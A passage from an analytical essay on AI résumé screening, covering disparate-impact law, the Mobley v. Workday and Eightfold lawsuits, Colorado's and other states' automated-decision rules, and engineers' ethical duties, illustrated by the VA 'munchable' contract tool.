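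For the first step, a common starting point is the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. It divides the selection rate of the less successful group by that of the most successful one. If a screener advances 30% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants, then

20% / 30% ≈ 0.67

which is below 0.8, so the guidelines would generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact.

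The rule is a rough guide. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, but with 1,000 in each it almost never would. The rule can also miss a real bias. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applicants, with a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names. The ratio was about 0.98, which easily passes the rule.

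Having a person make the final choice is not a defence by itself, and a balanced group of new employees does not excuse a biased screening step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion passed a state agency's written test at about 68% of the White rate, but the agency promoted so many of those who passed that Black candidates had the higher promotion rate overall. The Supreme Court held that candidates who failed the test could still challenge it.

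An employer that screens applicants with a language model may struggle most at the second step, where it has to show that the screen measures something the job requires. An engineer who wrote a prompt and never compared the scores with anyone's job performance has little evidence of that. A well-designed checklist of the job's requirements would be easier to defend than a score from 0 to 100 whose weights nobody chose.

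Older applicants have weaker protection. An employer can defeat an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have also held that the age law's rule on disparate impact doesn't protect job applicants. This matters for language models because every post-trained model that Bone and colleagues tested was less likely to pick candidates who appeared to be 45 or older.

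### Federal agencies step back

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. It had already taken down its 2023 guidance on hiring software, which warned employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool.

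Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the order does not change that statute, so applicants can still sue. States can also still enforce their own laws. But applicants have lost an investigator that could demand an employer's records. The programmer in 400th place sees only her own rejection email, so she can't calculate selection rates. To get the data, she needs a lawyer willing to spend years in court, as Derek Mobley's lawyers have done.

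### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*, in Financial Express, reports that one rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning and convinced him that no person was reading his applications. The hour suggests automation, but a model may not have judged him. A fixed rule about work permits could have rejected him at that time, or the email could have been queued after a recruiter approved it on Friday.

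Workday never considered employing Mobley, which made his case harder because federal discrimination laws mainly bind employers. But those laws also count an employer's agents as employers. Mobley argues that Workday's customers made it their agent by giving it a job that employers traditionally do, rejecting applicants. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed. She rejected his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports.

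Lin distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Mobley alleges that Workday's software does the latter. Under that distinction, a vendor would not be an agent if its form only filtered out people without a work permit, but it might be one if its language model rated how well each applicant's career fits the vacancy. In May 2025 Lin let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim.

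Workday answers that its tools make no hiring decisions and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". A customer with full control may still leave most applications unread, and Workday's customers probably differ in how many they read. Workday also says its technology assesses only qualifications, never race, age or disability. That would be a better defense against a claim of deliberate discrimination than against one of disparate impact. The plaintiffs say the software relies on "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Illness often causes such gaps, so software that relies on them could disadvantage disabled people even if it has no record of who is disabled.

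In the latest major ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the case. She let the disability claims based on proxies continue and dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She also allowed claims under California's discrimination law from people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. Workday had argued that California law does not cover a Texan who applies to a Texas employer. But the plaintiffs allege that the scoring and rejections came from systems Workday runs from its California headquarters, and lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explain that this was enough at an early stage of the case. Since several large vendors have their headquarters in California, the ruling could extend one of the stricter state laws to applicants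 across the country.

Lin ruled only that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, would break the law. She has not found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, or that Workday was an employer's agent. ITPro describes the ruling as the go-ahead for a class action, which makes it sound closer to a verdict than it was.

If Mobley eventually wins on this theory, American vendors will face a question much like the one in the SCHUFA case. The European judges considered how strongly the customer relied on the score, while Lin's test depends on what job the customer delegated. Under either approach, a vendor could not avoid responsibility just by calling its output advice. Nor could the employer avoid it, because applicants can sue both.

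### Are scores consumer reports?

A second lawsuit does not depend on proving discrimination. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring-software company Eightfold AI in a California court. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from sources beyond their applications, scores them from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job, and passes the scores to employers, who may reject the lowest-ranked applicants before anyone reviews their applications. Eightfold denies collecting data in this way and says it uses data that candidates choose to share and that its customers provide.

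The suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress passed because companies were compiling files on people who could neither see nor correct them. The Act covers more than credit. When a company assembles or evaluates information about someone's character or personal characteristics and reports it for use in hiring, that report can be a "consumer report". The employer needs the applicant's written permission to get one. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy. She can dispute any mistakes with the company that produced it.

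These rights would help the programmer more than a discrimination claim would. The software lost half her work history, an error that has nothing to do with her race or age. If the law treated her score as a consumer report, she would see the report before the rejection became final and could point out the missing job.

The main dispute will probably be whether Eightfold compiles its own reports or only supplies a tool that employers use to analyse their applicants' data. The more information a vendor adds from other sources, the more it resembles a credit agency. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 that the Act can cover algorithmic scores used in hiring, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025. Even if the applicants win completely, the Act would not cover employers whose own engineers build a screener, because those employers receive no report from an outside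 company.

### When a score counts in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the required risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026). Ordinary discrimination law still applies. The state added rights to be told about a tool, to correct its data and to ask for a human review.

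The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) imposes these duties when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law covers Colorado residents who apply for jobs and people elsewhere whom a business in Colorado considers for an opportunity there. It has no exemption for small employers.

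*Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, points out that the law also does not exempt employers whose staff review every output. Nobody can observe whether a score affected a recruiter's judgment, so the state's attorney general, whose department writes the detailed rules, presumed that it did.

The department's October draft applied the presumption when a decision-maker had seen the output and the decision agreed with it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the Chamber that this confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer who reaches the same answer independently looks no different from one who copied it. The objection is sound. If a model and a recruiter are each right about 95% of applicants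 and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on a yes-or-no answer about

0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 90%

of the time, even if the recruiter never sees the model's answer.

The department adopted its final rules on 19 November. In the text quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the presumption of influence no longer depends on agreement. It applies whenever a tool ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews the result before or during the decision. This removes the confusion the Chamber complained of but broadens the presumption.

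An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Those conditions are close to the definition of meaningful review. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews each candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but she can probably rebut it if she can document her review, though not if she simply hires the top name on the list.

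A recruiter who records her judgment before seeing the tool's score gives her employer much better evidence of independence than one who writes up her reasons afterwards. The rules also count decisions that went against the tool as evidence of independence, which creates a temptation to overrule it occasionally just to produce such evidence.

The employer cannot rebut the presumption for the 950 applicants whose applications went unread. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), the rules also cover outputs that narrow what a decision-maker considers, and the ranking did this.

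### A second look in Colorado

An employer covered by the law must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a tool. A prominent notice on the application page is enough. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

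The statute sets a fairly high standard for the human reviewer, who must have the authority to change the decision and training for the task. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, such as the résumé, and must not default to the tool's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the tool's limits and the main factors behind its result. Crenshaw argues that the draft rules went too far because the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. That reading omits the requirements to consider primary evidence and not to default to the tool's output, both of which a recruiter who spends three seconds on each file would violate.

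Colorado's rules were meant to settle how independent the reviewer must be. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, called for someone who, whenever feasible, had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. It also barred senior managers from steering the reviewer, required protection from retaliation, and prohibited any AI assistance. The October revision allowed reviewers from inside or outside the company but still required authority, training and attention to the underlying evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The final rules keep the ban on AI assistance, Staney reports. They also give the employer 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review.

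The ban is a sensible response to experiments in which people copied a model's bias, but it bars reviewers from using a model even to find the page where a 40-page academic CV mentions a licence.

The August draft also let the reviewer choose the kind of review. If a technical fault seemed likely, she could fix the tool and run it again, which would suit the programmer with the missing work history. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the cutoff, and she does not have to look further. That makes sense for a numerical cutoff, but it is much less clear what "worked" means for a language model, because nobody specified how many points to deduct for a missing SQL qualification.

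An employer can refuse a review that would not be commercially reasonable, but must support the refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Relevant factors include the harm to the person, the cost of the review and whether qualified reviewers are available. In the August draft, review was presumed reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, but a single job rejection would rarely meet that standard.

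If 95 of the 950 rejected applicants ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, including the written reasons, the reviews will take 47.5 hours. Reading all 950 applications before rejecting anyone would take the same time, at three minutes each. An employer that expects many requests may spend no more time if it reads every application first, which would also benefit applicants who would never have asked for a review.

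Reading first would also avoid a harmful delay. An applicant may wait 30 days for the notice and another 45 for the result of her review, and by then the employer has probably filled the job. Under the August draft, employers were to put the rejection on hold "where possible", but it is easier to pause a decision about a monthly housing benefit than one about a single vacancy.

The explanation could be harder to provide than the review. Under the August draft, an employer that could not accurately state the principal reasons for a rejection would break the rules. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) concluded that a tool whose vendor cannot supply those reasons would be unusable for employment decisions in Colorado. A language model will always supply reasons, but an employer would need the same kind of tests as under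 the Dun & Bradstreet judgment to find out whether those reasons are accurate.

The law is less clear for university applicants. A university covered by the federal law on student records can comply through its existing procedures for correcting those records, as long as an "eligible student" can ask for a correction and, where the law applies, reconsideration. But that federal law generally gives no rights to people the university never admitted, so a rejected applicant may be unable to use these procedures.

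### Who can enforce Colorado's law

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). If each of 950 missing notices counted as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $19 million. But until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an employer 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The programmer can complain to the attorney general but can't sue over a missing notice or a careless review.

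She can still sue for discrimination under existing state law. When a tool influenced the decision, Colorado divides liability between the tool's developer and the employer according to their fault. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

Colorado may not start enforcing the law on time. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging it in federal court, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the judge to block the law, which gives the company until 17 December. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the judge rules on that request. The duties still start on 1 January unless the judge blocks them, so an employer that waits for the ruling risks violating the law.

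### Chatbots whose rules forbid hiring decisions

Colorado's law excludes some general language models. It does not cover a system that answers people in ordinary language if the system is not contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended for use in consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits using its output in them.

The exclusion probably does little to help employers. OpenAI and Anthropic allow their models to be used in hiring decisions as long as a person reviews the decisions, which is arguably not a prohibition. A model maker could satisfy the second condition by banning such uses outright, as Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to doing. But an engineer who writes a screening prompt has configured the model for hiring, so the first condition is not met, whatever the policy says. The recruiter who asks ChatGPT for a percentage match has not configured the model,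 but she does intend to use the answer. Mondaq also expects the law to cover most uses of public and corporate language models in such decisions.

Model makers gain more from forbidding the use of their tools for high-stakes decisions, because a developer must give its customers documentation only if it sold or configured the tool for such decisions. A maker that forbids that use can reasonably say it did neither.

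A separate exclusion covers tools that only summarise or organise information for a person. It resembles Anthropic's exemption for internal summaries and has the same weakness. An employer loses the exclusion once the tool adds a score or recommendation that influences the result.

Colorado's law is also more lenient toward employers that build their own screeners than the EU's AI Act, which will give them a provider's duties. In Colorado, a company that builds a tool only for internal use is not a developer. It has a deployer's duties to applicants, but the law does not require it to test whether the tool works.

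### California's exemption for reviewed decisions

California has several sets of rules. Its Civil Rights Council's regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's discrimination law applies to automated hiring systems. They require employers to keep the related records for four years, and they make bias testing relevant to an employer's defense, but they give applicants no right to human review.

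California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer decisions than Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when technology replaces human decision-making. An employer avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A company with less than about $28 million in yearly revenue is covered only if it handles data on at least 100,000 people or households, or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

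A large employer whose recruiter properly considers all thousand applications is therefore outside the California rules, although in Colorado the same employer would have to prove its independence. If the recruiter reads only the top 50, the 950 unread rejections fall under both states' rules. California's approach gives employers a clearer reason to review applicants before rejecting them. But the employer is the first to judge whether its own review was good enough, and applicants it considers outside the rules may never hear about the tool.

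When the privacy rules apply, the employer must notify people beforehand and either let them opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to someone who can overturn the result. The employer doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the tool only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many employers will say their résumé screener meets these conditions, but few of those that merely wrote a prompt will have evidence that it does.

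California's SB 947, which starts on 1 July 2027, covers discipline and dismissal. It does not help someone whom an employer never hired.

### Illinois, New York City and the overall pattern

According to the law firm Seyfarth, Illinois has required employers since 1 January 2026 to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. The state also forbids uses that result in discrimination. New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity every year. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit uses the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without violating this law.

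| Rule | Trigger | Decisions covered | Human review | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output materially influences a decision | Jobs, education, housing, finance, insurance, health care, public services | On request, where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold |
| California privacy regulations | Technology replaces human decision-making | Jobs, education, housing, finance, health care | Opt-out or appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools | 1 January 2027 |
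| California civil rights regulations | Automated system used in employment | Employment | None required | October 2025 |
| Illinois | AI used in employment decisions | Employment | None required | 1 January 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Tool substantially assists or replaces discretion | Hiring and promotion | None required | Enforced since July 2023 |

None of these rules requires a person to read an application before the employer rejects it. Anthropic's usage policy may therefore require an employer that uses Claude to do more for applicants than the law in any of these places does, though applicants can't enforce the policy themselves.

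### Attempts to override the states

Some technology companies and the Trump administration want a single national policy in place of these state rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. He also criticised Colorado's 2024 law for its ban on algorithmic discrimination.

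An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling, and Congress hasn't passed one. Colorado has since dropped the duty that the order criticised, which removes one objection to the law, but xAI can amend its complaint to challenge the new version.

Voluntary commitments would not replace state rules on automated decisions if Congress overrode them. In September 2026 six makers of advanced models signed a White House accord on internal safety controls and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026). The accord covers the safety of the models but not what an employer does with a score, which Colorado regulates. If Congress overrode the state rules but left discrimination law alone, the programmer could still sue over a biased screener. For a lost page of her résumé, her best argument would be the untested one that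 her score is a consumer report.

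## What do engineers owe the people their systems judge?

Laws and usage policies place most of their duties on companies and agencies. But an individual engineer chose the software that lost half of the programmer's work history and wrote the prompt used to score what was left. What that engineer owes the programmer is harder to say, because several other people also contributed to the rejection.

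### Five contributors to one rejection

Suppose the employer bought its screener from a vendor, and the engineer works for that vendor.

| | Contribution to the rejection | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Trained a model that scores an incomplete résumé without questioning the gap | The vendor chose to use the model for hiring |
| Vendor | Sold the tool without testing it on two-column résumés | The employer decided how to use the ranking |
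| Engineer | Wrote the extraction code and the prompt | Her manager approved the design and set the deadline |
| Hiring manager | Told the recruiter to read only the top 50 | The vendor promised accurate rankings |
| Recruiter | Closed the vacancy without opening the other files | Nobody gave her time to read them |

All five excuses could be true, a situation the political scientist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands", according to NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game*. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three are that developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies own software without accepting liability for what it does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit the four barriers for machine learning.

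Engineers who build AI in modules may take responsibility only for the parts they control. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes this pattern, citing 2023 research in which Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers who build AI from components that others supply. In a résumé-screening tool, for instance, one engineer might check that the extraction software returns text, while another checks that the model returns a number between 0 and 100. Both tests can pass without anyone checking whether an applicant with a two-column résumé gets the score she deserves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that some risks arise only from the way components interact, and that suppliers often withhold what they know for commercial reasons. Building the tool in-house doesn't solve this, because sharing a task among teams and managers can also weaken accountability within one organisation,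 as *No One to Blame* (2026) notes.

When an automated system goes wrong, the person working most closely with it may get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined well-known accidents with automated systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone, as EPIC summarises the idea, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. The recruiter with three seconds for each rejection is in this position. So was Michael McDonald, whose typed signature made him appear responsible for cancelling grants he had tried to save.

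Moving all the blame from the recruiter to the engineer would only create another crumple zone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* usefully separates liability from answerability. Liability for compensation is divided among the parties, so if one pays more, the others pay less. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify one's part. All five contributors can owe a full account of what they did, and the engineer's account doesn't excuse the manager.

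*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while the organisation that uses the system remains primarily responsible. By that standard, the engineer has a great deal of responsibility for the missing work history but little for the decision to read only 50 files.

### Why the engineer has a duty

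An engineer can usually foresee this kind of harm. Résumé parsers are known to mishandle columns and text boxes, so she can't plausibly claim afterwards that the loss of text was unforeseeable.

The engineer can also see things that nobody else involved can easily see. The recruiter sees a score of 58, while the engineer can see that the extracted text ends halfway through the applicant's career. The applicant would spot the mistake immediately, but nobody shows her the text, so if the engineer doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

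Finally, she can change the design. A few lines of code could compare the length of the extracted text with the size of the original file and send suspicious cases to a person. A recruiter who misreads a résumé harms one applicant, but a fault that affects 5% of résumés harms about 50 people in a pool of 1,000, and others at the next vacancy.

### Why her duty has limits

Engineers rarely decide whether their employer will use a tool, where to set the cutoff or how many recruiters to hire. An engineer might also mistake a harmless cutoff for a reckless one because nobody has told her that the employer reopens every rejected file a week later. It would be unfair to hold engineers responsible for choices they couldn't make or facts they had no reason to know.

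A deeper objection is that many of these decisions are not the engineer's to veto. Voters choose governments, which decide what to fund, and employers may decide which skills they want. An engineer who quietly softens a prompt because she dislikes the policy replaces their judgment with her own, although nobody elected her. Engineers also disagree, so if each had a veto, policy would depend on which engineer got the assignment.

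I find no good answer to this objection if the duty is to make sure the outcome is right.

The objection is much weaker against a duty to tell decision-makers the truth about the tool. If an agency head cuts programmes because a model misread their cost, the engineer's silence has not helped carry out the voters' wishes. Testing the tool and reporting its faults helps the people with authority use it well. If they understand the faults and go ahead anyway, whether the engineer should refuse or report is a separate question.

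### What the professional codes ask

The best-known code is the *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018) of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals. According to its introduction, computing now identifies who should be "punished, promoted, and hired", among other things. The code tells professionals to disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties. It requires "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals must reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Even careful decision processes must offer "some avenue for redress of grievances".

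The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, an older code for software engineers written jointly with the ACM, is more specific. Engineers may approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. An engineer who has tried her prompt on only five résumés does not have a well-founded belief, even if she liked the answers. Engineers must also document significant problems, avoid misleading claims and tell their employer when a project is likely to fail. Managers must not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns or ask engineers to break the code.

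The general code of the IEEE, a worldwide society of engineers, includes many of the same duties in a shorter form. It adds that members should take on technical tasks only if they are qualified or have fully disclosed their limitations.

None of these codes gives engineers a veto over their employer's policy. Under the joint code, they should serve their employer's best interests as far as the public interest allows. The ACM wants members to challenge a bad rule through existing channels before they break it, but it also says that a professional's own ethical judgment should be the final guide in deciding whether to work on an assignment.

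### Which codes can anyone enforce?

The ACM can discipline only its members. Under its enforcement procedures as of 2022, a complaint normally has to arrive within 180 days of the violation, and penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. The ACM may decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the dispute, as could be true of almost any dispute over an employer's screening tool. Its Appeals Committee now hears appeals against sanctions.

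The ACM does use these powers. Communications of the ACM describes action against a member over conduct around two research conferences, following a joint investigation with the IEEE. But that case concerned the ACM's own activities, unlike a rejected applicant's complaint about a vendor's engineer. The IEEE's ethics reporting line does not accept complaints about members' employers, and the joint code lists no penalties. Even an expelled engineer would rarely lose her job, since few employers require membership.

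US states license the engineers who sign off on bridges and can stop them from doing that work by taking the licence away. Most software engineers need no licence, so they don't face this penalty. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to approve only documents that conform to applicable standards. If someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. This duty to notify would fit hiring poorly, because a lost interview doesn't endanger life or property.

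The closest comparison is with psychologists who design hiring tests, because an engineer who writes a screening prompt is in effect designing one, usually without a psychologist's training or obligations. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should use tests with established validity for the people being assessed, or explain the limits of the results. They remain responsible for interpreting a test properly even when an automated service scores it. Psychologists can lose their licence for misconduct, although many who work in hiring don't have one. University admissions officers have no such licence, but their professional associations give them ethical guidance.

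Codes of conduct can also change with the technology. The UK's Institution of Civil Engineers revised its code in April 2026, partly because of AI (ICE, 2026).

### Reading the code made no measurable difference

An unenforced code of ethics could still be worthwhile if it changed what engineers do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined starting work as lead developer at a new company. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, while the rest read that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. Both groups then chose one of two actions, or said they were unsure, for each of 11 dilemmas.

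Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars kept within pollution limits only when their software detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

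With groups this small, the experiment would have missed an effect of 15 percentage points more often than not. The control group had also read a reminder about ethics, so the researchers were not comparing a code with nothing. Participants were answering a questionnaire about an imaginary company, without the pressure of a manager waiting for the software. The result is good evidence against a large effect from a brief reading, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and others that found no effect.

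Knowing about a real scandal was more clearly associated with students' choices. None of the 19 who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers didn't choose which students knew the story, so the difference may arise because students who follow the news are more cautious anyway. Still, an engineer may learn more from the history of one failed screening tool than from a list of principles.

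Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that keeping the code up to date was still admirable. A code may also help in a way the experiment didn't test. An engineer who tells her manager that the tool isn't ready can point to her profession's written standard, so the objection isn't just her opinion.

### Four duties an engineer can carry out

An engineer first owes applicants a test of the system on the actual task. A model's general benchmark scores don't show how it handles this employer's criteria, résumés and cutoff. She should run realistic applications through the whole system, from upload to rejection email, because many faults appear only when the components interact. Someone who knows the job should decide what the right results are. The engineer has to repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes.

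The engineer also owes the people who rely on the tool a written statement of its limits. A useful one might read: "In 100 test résumés, the software lost text from 12, mostly those with two columns. Nobody has compared the scores with job performance." The recruiter needs to see this beside the scores, because a warning that appears only in technical documentation protects the engineer more than the applicants. If the engineer's manager allows no time for testing, the statement should record that.

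An engineer should refuse to support misleading claims of human review. Suppose her employer promises on its careers page that a person reads every application, but she knows from the system's records that nobody opened 950 of them. She shouldn't repeat the promise to a customer or regulator, or design a button marked "Reviewed" that confirms 200 rejections at once. She doesn't have to decide how much review the company should do, since her employer can choose either to read the applications or to correct the page.

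Finally, she should keep records and build a way to appeal. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how poor record-keeping across AI supply chains creates a "nobody's fault" environment, where it is hard to find the point of failure or the party able to fix it. For each applicant, the system should keep the original résumé, the extracted text, the prompt, the model version and the score, and record whether anyone opened the file before the rejection. But she should collect only the personal information necessary and set a date for deleting it, as the ACM code also calls for. An appeal route needs a way to submit corrections and a way to pause a rejection. She can build both, but only her employer can give someone the authority to reconsider the decision.

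These duties depend on what an engineer knows and controls. They don't make her responsible for a manager who reads the warning and ignores it, but she can't meet them by assuming that somebody else will check.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined DOGE at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the military. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. According to a June 2025 ProPublica report, Lavingia had nearly 15 years' experience in software but none in government or health care. He finished the first version of a contract-screening tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

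The tool used older OpenAI models to judge whether each contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it, from its first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words. The prompt excluded "direct patient care" from cancellation but left important terms undefined, according to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. One covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. The model had marked every field for that contract "not found" but recommended cancelling it.

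These were contracts with companies, so the tool didn't judge individual people the way a résumé screener does. But patients depended on many of the services, and the engineer's position was much the same.

In his defence, Lavingia writes in *DOGE Days* that DOGE had "no direct authority" and that agency heads made the real decisions. He told ProPublica that he passed his list to VA employees and that nobody terminated a contract "without human review". He also blamed a lack of time and proper tools, and said VA staff later corrected the errors in contract values. The VA says its contracting experts and senior staff review contracts several times before cancelling any.

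This defence has some merit. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them on the tool's list. This overlap doesn't show that the tool caused those cancellations, or that nobody reviewed them properly. But VA employees told reporters they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters. If the later reviews worked the same way, they offered little protection against a bad recommendation.

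The defence doesn't excuse the lack of adequate testing. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Together they would have come to about $37 billion. Sorting the results by price would have revealed the repeated figure, and public databases held the correct values. Reading 20 flagged contracts in full would also have helped. If one flag in five was wrong, the chance of finding at least one mistake would have been

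1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

Lavingia revised the prompt after seeing some results. He told ProPublica that he probably wrote one section after a DOGE colleague complained that the tool wasn't "aggressive enough". ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors were for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Testing for missed cancellations but not wrongful ones made the tool more likely to recommend cutting something patients needed.

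He was later frank about the tool's limits, telling ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA employees needed that warning when they received the list, and they also needed to know that the model had read only the opening pages. Neither his account nor ProPublica's mentions a written warning to them.

His statement about human review may have been sincere, and nobody has shown that it was false. But he didn't control what happened to the list after he handed it over. An engineer in that position can truthfully say that employees receive the list, but shouldn't vouch for how carefully they check it unless he knows.

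Lavingia did better on openness. He published a version of the code in late March with Elon Musk's approval, and contractors who saw it wrote to him to ask how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. The VA, by contrast, had not disclosed AI's role in choosing contracts to cut, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. But published code doesn't record why the model flagged a particular contract, and contractors can't appeal a decision by writing privately to an engineer.

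Lavingia could have done all of this without blocking the policy, which he had no authority to overrule. The president had ordered agencies to cut contracts "where appropriate and consistent with applicable law", but the prompt didn't identify the contracts that federal law required. A better-tested tool would have followed the order more closely and protected patients.

Lavingia's superiors had duties too. Under the joint code, managers should take education and experience into account when they assign work, but the VA's leaders let a newcomer with no knowledge of hospitals decide how a model should recognise patient care. ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans. An investigator could ask Lavingia about his testing of the tool but would have to ask the VA's leaders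 why they accepted its list.

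## When should an engineer or employee object, and what protects them?

An engineer may test her tool and report its faults in writing, and the company may still decide to deploy it. Her next step should depend on how serious the harm is, how sure she is of it and what she can still try inside the company.

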